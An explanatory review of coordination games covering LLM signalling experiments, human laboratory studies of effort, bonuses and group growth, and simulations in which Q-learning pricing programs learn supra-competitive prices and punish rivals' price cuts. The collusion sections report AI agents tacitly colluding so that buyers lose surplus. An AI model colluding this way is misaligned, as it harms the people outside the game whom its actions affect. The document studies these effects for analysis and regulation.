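Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models avoid arbitrary codes without such training. In one game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp, which doesn't change the payoff, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the payoff by 5. Bob can also decline to guess, for a payoff of 0.5. If Bob reads the lamp correctly with probability q and always guesses, signalling yields 20q − 10 on average. This is better than the certain 5 from removing the wall only when q is above 3/4, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Between strangers with no shared code, q is 1/2.

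Many leading models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always lit the lamp for a cat, which worked well when its partner was a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own interpretation as the natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall instead. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

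Telling the models that they were playing a copy of themselves made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It lit the lamp for both animals instead, so its signal carried no information.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same written principles for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. The principles didn't specify what the lamp meant, but with them the models consistently removed the wall and got 5. In this game the principles would help even if only one player had them. Alice can remove the wall by herself, and if Bob declines to interpret an unfamiliar signal, he gets 0.5 instead of risking a loss of 10.

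## Coordination experiments with people

The language models that had written principles chose the safe action because they couldn't count on a stranger to read their signal. People who can't talk to one another often make a similar choice, even when they play together for many rounds and would all gain if everyone chose a more ambitious action. Economists have studied this in the laboratory with stag hunts that have more players and more than two actions.

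### The minimum-effort game

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had each player choose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. In dollars, a player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort.

| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
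| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. All players do best if everyone chooses 7, but only an effort of 1 guarantees a payoff of 0.70 whatever the others do.

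If everyone is at the same effort, a player who moves up one level pays 0.10 more and gets 0.20 back only if everyone else moves up too. The move is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 50%. In a pair, that is just the chance that the partner moves up, but in a group of 15 whose members decide independently, each of the other 14 must be more than 95% likely to move up. A stag hunt that needed every hunter, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, would raise these thresholds to 75% for a pair and 98% for a group of 15.

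Van Huyck and colleagues ran seven groups of 14 to 16 people for ten rounds, usually showing them only the lowest effort after each round. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in every group. Some of the same people later played in fixed pairs, and 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later experiments. This is where groups stood in the fifth round:

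| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain why the large groups failed. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that when the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never do worse than choosing less, 84% of players chose 7 immediately and 96% did by the fifth round. Within five rounds after the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% of players were choosing 1.

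This temporary change in payoffs had no lasting benefit. One likely reason is that choosing 7 when it carries no risk is poor evidence that a player will choose it when it's risky. Another is that a 96% chance of each player choosing 7 isn't enough in a large group. With 15 players, at least one would choose a lower number in 46% of rounds.

### The median game

A group's history matters much more when one player can't drag everyone down. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, replaced the lowest effort with the median, usually in groups of nine. In the main version, a player earned

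0.60 + 0.10 × median − 0.05 × (median − own effort)².

If everyone chooses the same effort, the payoffs are the same as in the minimum-effort game, from 0.70 at 1 to 1.30 at 7. But the median now falls below 7 only if at least five of the nine players choose less than 7. A player who expects the median to stay where it is does best to match it, so a group that starts with a median of 4 tends to stay there, with each player earning 1.00.

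Crawford reports that first-round medians varied considerably between groups. With three minor exceptions, every group then settled completely on its own first-round median within five or ten rounds.

This looks like lock-in, but the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli offers another explanation for such patterns. Cautious people might produce a low median in every round because of their caution, even if the first round had no influence on the later ones. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to impose different histories on similar groups.

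### Raising a bonus and cutting it back

Brandts and Cooper (2004) did this in *A Change Would Do You Good*, a working paper that a journal published in 2006. They formed 58 "firms" of four people who played together for 30 rounds. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − 5 × own hours + B × lowest hours in the firm.

The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds, which made extra work barely worthwhile even if everyone joined in. By round 10, the lowest hours were 0 in 45 of the 58 firms. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms and left it at 6 in the other ten. A higher bonus lowers the confidence an employee needs before leaving 0:

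| Bonus rate | Chance needed that all three colleagues also move up | Chance needed for each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% |
| 8 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 36% | 71% |

In the firms without a rise, the average of the lowest hours stayed flat. Of the 38 firms that were at 0 and got a rise, 27 had left 0 by round 20, and in 15 of them all four employees worked 40 hours.

The results contain no evidence that more than doubling the bonus helps more than raising it by a third. With a bonus of 14, 7 of 24 stuck firms reached full effort, compared with 8 of the 14 given a bonus of 8 or 10. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six, so it's weak evidence that a large bonus does harm.

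All 38 firms had at least one employee who responded strongly, immediately adding 20 hours or more, and firms with more of these employees tended to end higher. The number of employees who increased their hours by any amount didn't predict the outcome.

After ten rounds with the bonus at 14, the experimenters returned it to 6 in ten firms. By then, the lowest hours had risen above 0 in eight of these firms. Four of the eight kept their level, two of them after a dip, and the other four fell. In the two that recovered from a dip, the colleagues of whoever had cut back kept their own hours high, whereas in the four that fell, some colleagues cut back too. In nine other firms, the experimenters reduced the bonus from 14 to 10, and the average lowest hours rose.

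Firms with a bonus of 6 therefore worked harder if their bonus had earlier been 14. The experimenters imposed that history, so Al-Ubaydli's objection is much weaker here than in the median game. The temporary bonus also did better than free effort had done in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. Brandts and Cooper's groups were much smaller, and their players saw everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, so a few people could lead more easily.

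Delaying the bonus increase made it slightly less effective. When the bonus rose to 14 after 20 rounds instead of ten, employees responded just as strongly at first, but those who had raised their effort were quicker to lower it again when others didn't follow. This difference was significant under only one of the two statistical methods that Brandts and Cooper used.

### Why a reward learner would miss the bonus

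In a firm where everyone works 0 hours, the bonus is B × 0, which is 0 whatever the bonus rate B. An employee who stays at 0 hours gets 200 both before and after the rate rises, and one who works 40 hours alone gets 0 both times. A Q-learner in this position would therefore receive the same rewards as before until all four employees happened to work more than 0 hours in the same round. If each explores in 10% of rounds and then picks one of the five levels at random, this happens about once in 24,000 rounds.

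In the next round, average hours went from 8 to 24 in the firms that got a bonus rise. Brandts and Cooper think the rise worked mainly as a signal. Employees already knew that they would all gain by working harder, but they didn't know when the others would try, and the announcement gave them a time to do it together. In the firms without a rise, merely pausing to announce the unchanged bonus raised average hours from 9 to 16. That response was too weak to raise the lowest hours, and it faded within five rounds.

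Brandts and Cooper also fitted learning models to the early rounds and simulated what would happen next. The most elaborate model included players who learned from both the payoffs they received and the payoffs other choices would have brought, and some who predicted how the others would learn. In the simulations, hours rose a little when the bonus went up, then fell below their starting level.

The simulation's main error was in how slow starters behaved. In the stuck firms, people who still chose 0 hours in the first round after the rise averaged 14 in the next, while their simulated counterparts averaged 3. The people joined in after seeing colleagues try. Tripling the share of simulated players who looked ahead didn't prevent the decline.

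The finding that a small bonus works as well as a large one therefore shouldn't be applied to simple reward learners. To steer them, a designer has to reward each learner's own action, as the earlier bonus for every stag hunter did, and the size of that reward matters. A language model that reads an announcement might respond more like people do, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Incentives or communication

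If a bonus works by coordinating people, asking them to move together might work as well. Brandts and Cooper (2005) tested this in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, with 86 firms of four employees. Again the firms played for up to 30 rounds, and the bonus was 6 for the first ten. In 76 of the firms, a fifth participant then took over as manager, set the bonus each round, and earned more when the lowest hours were higher. Employees now saw only the lowest hours, which made it harder for one of them to lead by example.

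Some managers could only change the bonus. Others could also send messages to the employees, and in a third group the employees could write back to the manager but not to one another. The experimenters ran sessions in Cleveland and Barcelona. These are the average lowest hours after the managers took over:

| Communication | Average bonus | Cleveland | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 5.1 (10 firms) | 3.5 (18 firms) |
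| Manager to employees | 9.3 | 15.4 (20 firms) | 4.9 (7 firms) |
| Both ways | 9.9 | 28.0 (6 firms) | 16.9 (15 firms) |

Bonuses were similar in all three conditions, so they can't explain much of the difference. Letting employees reply had a clear benefit in both cities. The evidence that messages from the manager alone helped comes mostly from Cleveland, and the effect was only marginally significant once the researchers adjusted for location and starting effort.

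The most successful managers asked for high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain, and drew attention to the bonus. Asking for more effort was associated with about 104 more in profit per round, compared with an average profit of 315. Raising the bonus by one point was associated with about 22 less in profit, because the extra pay cost more than the extra work brought in. The analysis controlled for effort in the previous two rounds, but managers chose their own messages, so the messages may not have caused the gains. The most useful messages from employees gave advice on how to approach their colleagues.

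These firms had only four employees. Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber tried another way to get a large group to choose high effort, by starting with a pair. He used the minimum-effort game with 0.40 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't affect the incentives. In five control groups, 12 people played together from the start for 12 rounds. The other 12 groups played 22 rounds. Each began with two people, and newcomers joined on a schedule everyone knew, nearly always one at a time, until 12 people were playing. In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen each earlier round's lowest effort. In the other three, they had waited in another room and knew nothing about the group's history.

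| How the group formed | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 players |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, newcomers didn't know the history | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers stayed at 7 as they grew to 12 players and for at least two rounds at full size. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they reached 12. With each group counted as one observation, the difference from the control groups is only marginally significant. But all 14 of the earlier groups with eight or more players were at 1 by the fifth round, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

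Slow growth helps because it leaves only one person's choice in doubt at a time. If 11 players have settled on 7 and a twelfth joins, each of the 11 does best to stay at 7 if the newcomer is more than 50% likely to choose it. If all 12 start together, a player does best to choose 7 only if each of the other 11 is more than 94% likely to choose it. In a stag hunt that required every hunter, these thresholds would be 75% and 97%.

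This works only if newcomers know what to do. In the three groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the history, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn. The lowest effort in these groups was below 7 by the time they had four players and 1 by the time they had eight.

With Q-learners, a designer could give newcomers the history by copying an experienced learner's Q-values. A large group would stay at effort 7 only if the learners also rarely explored. With 12 learners that pick one of the seven efforts at random when they explore, effort 7 remains the best choice only if the exploration rate is below about 7%. With two learners, it remains the best choice even if they explore in slightly more than half of rounds.

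Weber set the schedule himself, but in a related experiment he had four participants act as managers and decide when to add people. All four grew their groups too fast at first, and the lowest effort dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 players at efforts of 6 and 7. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports an experiment in which players could leave or merge groups, and larger groups could earn more. Most of the communities ended up with large groups at an efficient outcome. These groups grew from small ones that had already established maximum effort as the norm.

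### When a precedent carries over

In Weber's most successful groups, a precedent survived nine or ten small changes to the game. Precedents did much worse when the game changed abruptly. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, people who chose high effort when it was free didn't keep it up once it cost money again. Failure didn't carry over either, since people who had just fallen to effort level 1 in a large group could still reach level 7 in pairs.

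A precedent can also carry over to a different kind of game. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer reported in 2000 that a history of efficient play in coordination games increased later cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas.

People may learn how effort changes as well as what level to expect. In one of Weber's groups, the lowest effort fell by one when someone joined, and players seem to have taken this as a rule. Several later lowered their effort when they knew a newcomer was coming. A Q-learner that treats every round as the same situation can't learn such a rule, because it keeps one estimate per action and no record of when the group grows.

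### Leaving a harmful norm

All these groups were trying to reach a better outcome in a game whose rules they knew. A convention can also become harmful because people's preferences change while their behaviour stays the same. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created this situation in the laboratory by gradually shifting participants' preferences. Each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the old norm against the disadvantage of acting differently from the others. The experiment had no committed minority like Centola and colleagues' confederates, so any change had to start with ordinary participants.

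In a threshold model, a person's willingness to deviate from a norm depends on how many others have already done so. One such model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

A simple example shows how the cost of being out of step can preserve a bad norm. Suppose people meet in random pairs, following the new norm is worth 1 to each person, and both lose c if they follow different norms. The new norm is then the better choice when the share of people following it is above

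(1 − 1/c) / 2.

The threshold is 25% at c = 2, 40% at c = 5 and 45% at c = 10. It never reaches 50%, so the new norm is always risk-dominant as well as better for everyone. But when c is above 1 and nobody follows the new norm yet, the first person to switch is worse off.

When Andreoni and colleagues let participants set this penalty, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. In the example, a planner who temporarily reduced the penalty c below 1 would make switching worthwhile even for someone who switched alone. Once enough people had switched, the planner could restore the old penalty, which would then protect the new norm. This would also work on simple reward learners that occasionally explore, because each would be rewarded for switching whatever the others did.

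## Unintended steering: pricing algorithms and deployment choices

Pricing programs are the best-studied case of learners settling on an outcome that nobody chose. Each firm sets its program to raise only that firm's profit. In simulations, competing programs often learn to charge well above the competitive price, even though they exchange no messages and have no instructions to cooperate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, though they disagree about whether it is really collusion.

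### How the programs reached high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used two Q-learners as sellers of similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make, and each seller chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The competitive price, where neither seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. Their demand formula gives these profits per round:

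| Own price | Rival charges the monopoly price | Rival charges the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Competitive | 0.37 | 0.22 |

In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, because the competitive price earns more whatever the rival does. Repetition can turn it into a stag hunt, as it did for the retaliators described earlier. Suppose each seller can either always charge the competitive price, or charge the monopoly price until its rival cuts its price and then charge the competitive price forever. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, the retaliating strategy is better if there is more than about a 5% chance that the rival uses it too. High prices are then risk-dominant as well as better for both sellers. The programs had far more than two strategies, so this is only a rough guide to what they would learn.

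Each program saw both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations, and kept a Q-value for every price in each one. It chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues stopped a run once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit gain on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main setting it was 85%, which put profits about 44% above the competitive level.

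Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

### Design details that change the price

Programs without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, and in these simulations they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Impatience had a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list could alone account for up to 12%.

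Learners don't always need memory to cooperate, though. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes learners that cooperate without any means of punishing each other. Each learner's estimates depend on what both learners do, so the estimates become correlated, which can keep both at a high price.

The profit gain stayed above 70% for all the starting Q-values Calvano and colleagues tried. It was lowest when the programs began with Q-values based on a rival that priced competitively or retaliated permanently. The programs colluded almost perfectly when they did no random exploration but started with Q-values high enough to make them try every price.

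What a seller learns about prices it didn't charge can matter more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs updated their estimates for every price after each round, using what each price would have earned. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. If it earned a poor profit from a low price because its rival's price was also low, it may never correct that estimate, even if the same price would do well now.

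The number of sellers and the length of the price list also had an effect in Calvano and colleagues' simulations:

| Setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, 100 prices | 70% |

Part of the decline comes from too little exploration. A third seller increases the number of Q-values per program from 3,375 to about 50,000, while the exploration schedule stays the same. When the programs explored more, three sellers reached almost 75%. Longer price lists had a different effect in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), where sellers take turns. The sellers settled on collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly went through price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

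### A convention that belongs to the pair

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) casts doubt on whether the programs punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then switched learning off. The pairs averaged 0.67 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A forced price cut produced the same drop and recovery as before, but in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price rise. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

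They also paired the programs with a hand-written program that retaliates and that started at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but a seller that knew its partner's fixed strategy and planned the best sequence of prices against it would have earned 17.5% more on average. Both programs were already playing their best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so almost none of the pairs had strictly reached an equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because exploration had stopped and neither program tried the better plan. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions were at equilibrium, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier check covered only one-step changes. They trained only five pairs to the original stopping rule, and the possible improvement in those was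 smaller, at 10.4%.

Re-pairing the trained programs across separate runs lowered the price index from 0.67 to 0.13. The index fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. What a program had learned was of little use with one it hadn't trained with, as is true of the codes that separately trained agents invent.

### When the worst-paid learner decides

The way learners explore can favour collusion more systematically. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, studied players who explore less when they earn more. Each player holds a belief about what the others do and plays a nearly best reply to it. Now and then it checks the belief against what it has observed. If they disagree, it draws a new belief at random. If they agree, it still draws a new one with probability

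ξ^f(u),

where u is the payoff it expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

Two hunters with ξ = 0.1 and f(u) = u each get 4 at the stag convention, so each explores after one in 10,000 successful checks. At the hare convention, each gets 3 and explores after one in 1,000. One exploration can end either convention. If a stag hunter comes to believe that its partner hunts hare, it switches to hare. Both hunters' beliefs are then wrong, so both need new ones. If the hunters consider only two beliefs, that the partner hunts stag or that it hunts hare, and draw each equally often, they spend about 91% of their time at stag.

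When all mistakes were equally likely, hare won because leaving it took more simultaneous mistakes. Here one player is enough to upset either convention, so the outcome depends on how often someone explores. The player with the lowest f(u) explores most. Yang and Wu prove that, as ξ approaches zero, players spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(u).

A player can influence which outcome is favoured through its own exploration rule. In the battle of the sexes described earlier, when both players use the same rule, play favours B, with payoffs of 5 and 4, over A, with payoffs of 10 and 2. But if the first player explores as though its payoffs were a tenth of their real size, it becomes the player more likely to move play away from either outcome, and play favours A.

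Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended the result to repeated games, including a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. For example, let the price be 12 minus the total output of two firms with no costs. The last column is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did:

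| Outcome | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Shared monopoly | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The firms can sustain the shared monopoly by both producing 4 for two rounds after either deviates. If outputs are whole numbers, a firm that cheats gains at most 2 and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. This deters cheating if the firms remember two rounds and have a discount factor above about 0.62.

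Raising the lowest payoff helps everyone in the stag hunt because everyone affected is a player. In the Cournot market, the same rule raises each firm's profit from 16 to 18, but the buyers, who aren't players, lose 14.

Wang and Wu prove that collusion becomes inevitable under certain conditions. By this they mean that in every stochastically stable outcome, even the worst-paid firm earns more than the lowest profit at the competitive equilibrium. The main conditions are:

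- Some combination of outputs pays every firm more than the competitive one.
- The firms remember enough past rounds and care enough about future profits.
- They observe one another's output with little noise.
- They all use the same exploration rule, under which higher profits mean less exploration.
- Their replies are close enough to optimal, their beliefs detailed enough and their checks strict enough.

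If the firms are also identical, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. The lowest profit that this process selects, as estimated by the firms, never falls as memory gets longer.

The theorem describes the limit of very rare exploration, so it can't be used to predict how long collusion takes to appear. Wang and Wu's firms also need a model of the market and must coordinate when they start and restart their learning periods. Calvano and colleagues' programs had no such model or coordination, so the theorem doesn't explain their high prices. It does show that a designer who only wants dissatisfied learners to explore more could accidentally make collusion likely.

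### Is the training time realistic?

Calvano and colleagues found that programs took 850,000 rounds to settle with settings in the middle of the range they tested. That is 97 years if sellers change prices every hour, or about eight years if they change them every five minutes.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this gives no reason for alarm. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for more than 99% of the total that a program is meant to maximise, and at that point it's still choosing almost entirely at random. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) adds that both firms have to commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment and give it the same settings and price list, although the first alternative pricing rule that the researchers tried did better. Firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to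 arrange all that.

Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the programs take a long time to train, but noted that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train them in simulation before using them. When they paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, which would be years if prices were set hourly.

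Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also think that firms are unlikely to train pricing programs in the live market, because exploration costs too much. They found that programs trained in simulation usually fell back to competitive prices when they faced a new rival. But high prices carried over to new rivals when each program's only input was its own last price, so limiting what sellers observe can make collusion more robust.

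The objection is weaker when programs learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs can learn to collude faster without built-in knowledge of economics. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes Q-learners with neural networks that learned to collude sooner than standard Q-learners, though with slightly lower profits. When one competed against a standard Q-learner, it exploited the slower program instead of colluding.

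*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) finds that when firms choose their own exploration settings, rather than being assumed to use matching ones, every equilibrium of that choice is still collusive. Language models may avoid the long training, since they don't start with random prices. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite experiments in which pricing agents built on such models reached prices above the competitive level.

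The objection is therefore strong against the claim that simple Q-learning threatens real markets. In any case, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The objection applies less to other learners, or to what happens once programs have settled on a high price.

### Bringing prices down

A regulator or marketplace operator could try to steer learning programs towards lower prices. In a 2023 paper, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin blamed seemingly collusive prices on too little exploration, which suggests making sellers explore more. Calvano and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their programs earned most when they explored extensively. When programs were paired with new rivals, switching exploration back on restored the original level of collusion. This fits the rough calculation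 above, in which heavy exploration tends to move learners to the risk-dominant outcome, which for patient sellers may be the high price.

Other changes lowered prices or profits in simulations, although most of the experimenters weren't testing regulations:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-pair programs, learning off | Price index | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Re-pair programs, learning on | Profit gain | 85% | About 20%, then a partial recovery |
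| Let one firm enter and leave at random | Profit gain | 85% | Below 60% |
| Offer 200 prices instead of 15 | Price index | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Re-pairing works only until the programs adapt, so an operator would have to keep re-pairing them faster than they can relearn. The effect of a longer price list is also uncertain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time fixed as the list grew, so their programs had less practice with each price. Calvano and colleagues let training continue until the programs settled and still found a 70% profit gain with 100 prices.

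An operator could also delay when sellers learn a rival's price. In the market above, suppose a seller undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount and its rival can't respond for 19 rounds. Undercutting then pays, even if the rival charges the competitive price forever afterwards. In practice, the rival might notice its falling sales sooner.

A regulator could instead restrict which algorithms firms use. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) discusses algorithms that guarantee no swap regret, which means that a seller could have gained almost nothing on average by replacing every use of one price with another. Under one reasonable definition of collusion, such algorithms don't collude. The rule would probably have to cover all sellers, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025)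 finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

### Seeds, selected runs and default settings

The random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, can also determine where learners end up. Calvano and colleagues ran the same two programs with the same settings 1,000 times. The programs settled on the same steady price in only 28% of runs. The most common price, 1.78, accounted for less than a fifth of those runs, and the rest ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. Giving the programs more prices to choose from can remove most of this variation. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations with at least 100 prices, nearly all pairs settled at almost the same level. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends on the environment as well as the size of the effect.

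Developers often train several versions and keep the one that scores best, which can steer the outcome unintentionally. Under the replicator equation, a stag hunt that starts from a random share of stag hunters ends at stag one time in four. A team that runs it ten times and keeps the run with the highest payoff has a 94% chance of getting stag hunters. For sellers, the same practice selects for collusion. The price index in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's main experiment had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten pairs would average about 0.95, close to the monopoly price, even though the developer looked only at profits. The winning score would also be weak evidence of how either program would do with a new partner.

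Default settings can be just as decisive when learners share them. Suppose two Q-learning hunters start with estimates of 0 for both animals, don't explore and break ties by choosing the first action on their list. If both lists begin with stag, the hunters get 4 each and hunt stag forever, and they likewise never switch from hare if both lists begin with hare. If the lists differ, one hunter keeps hunting stag alone and getting 0, because its estimates stay tied and stag is first on its list. Real software has many such defaults, including soft updating and automatic safety stops.

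### Equilibrium selection risk

Trivedi and colleagues extend this concern to the release of capable AI systems. People, institutions and other programs adapt to a new system, and they may settle into a bad equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues call this danger equilibrium selection risk. They suggest that the timing, scale and interface of a release may determine which equilibrium is reached, and that habits and infrastructure may then lock it in.

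The stag hunt shows how the timing and scale of a deployment could matter. Suppose 80% of a population hunts stag, and a company releases an agent that always hunts hare. If each hunter meets the agent in more than about 6% of encounters, the chance of meeting a stag hunter falls below 75%, and the population starts to move towards hare. If the company released the agent three units of time later, when about 94% hunt stag, the agent would need to make up about 20% of encounters to have the same effect. If the company withdrew the agent only after the stag share had fallen below 75%, the population would still end at hare.

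Experiments in simpler settings have shown that starting values and training partners change the prices that programs reach, and that committed minorities have overturned conventions in laboratory groups. Trivedi and colleagues point to recommendation systems that increase polarisation as a sign that deployed systems already cause collective harm. But they don't measure whether the timing or interface of any actual release moved a society from one equilibrium to another, so that claim rests on models of thresholds and lock-in.

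They argue that competition will weed out uncooperative systems only if those systems deal repeatedly with identifiable partners and there are ways to build reputations and punish bad behaviour. AI systems often lack these conditions. In pricing, however, repeated dealings with a known rival also allow sellers to keep prices high, so cooperation among the agents can come at the expense of everyone else.

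Another objection is that AI systems haven't yet caused a catastrophic coordination failure, so researchers should wait for evidence. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the evidence is clear. This is a reason to look for the problem early, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is.

To look for it, they propose testing a system with partners that adapt to it, because a fixed test can't show which equilibrium the system and its partners will reach. The partners also need to be realistic. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs adapted to each other throughout training, yet the high prices they learned were specific to that pair.
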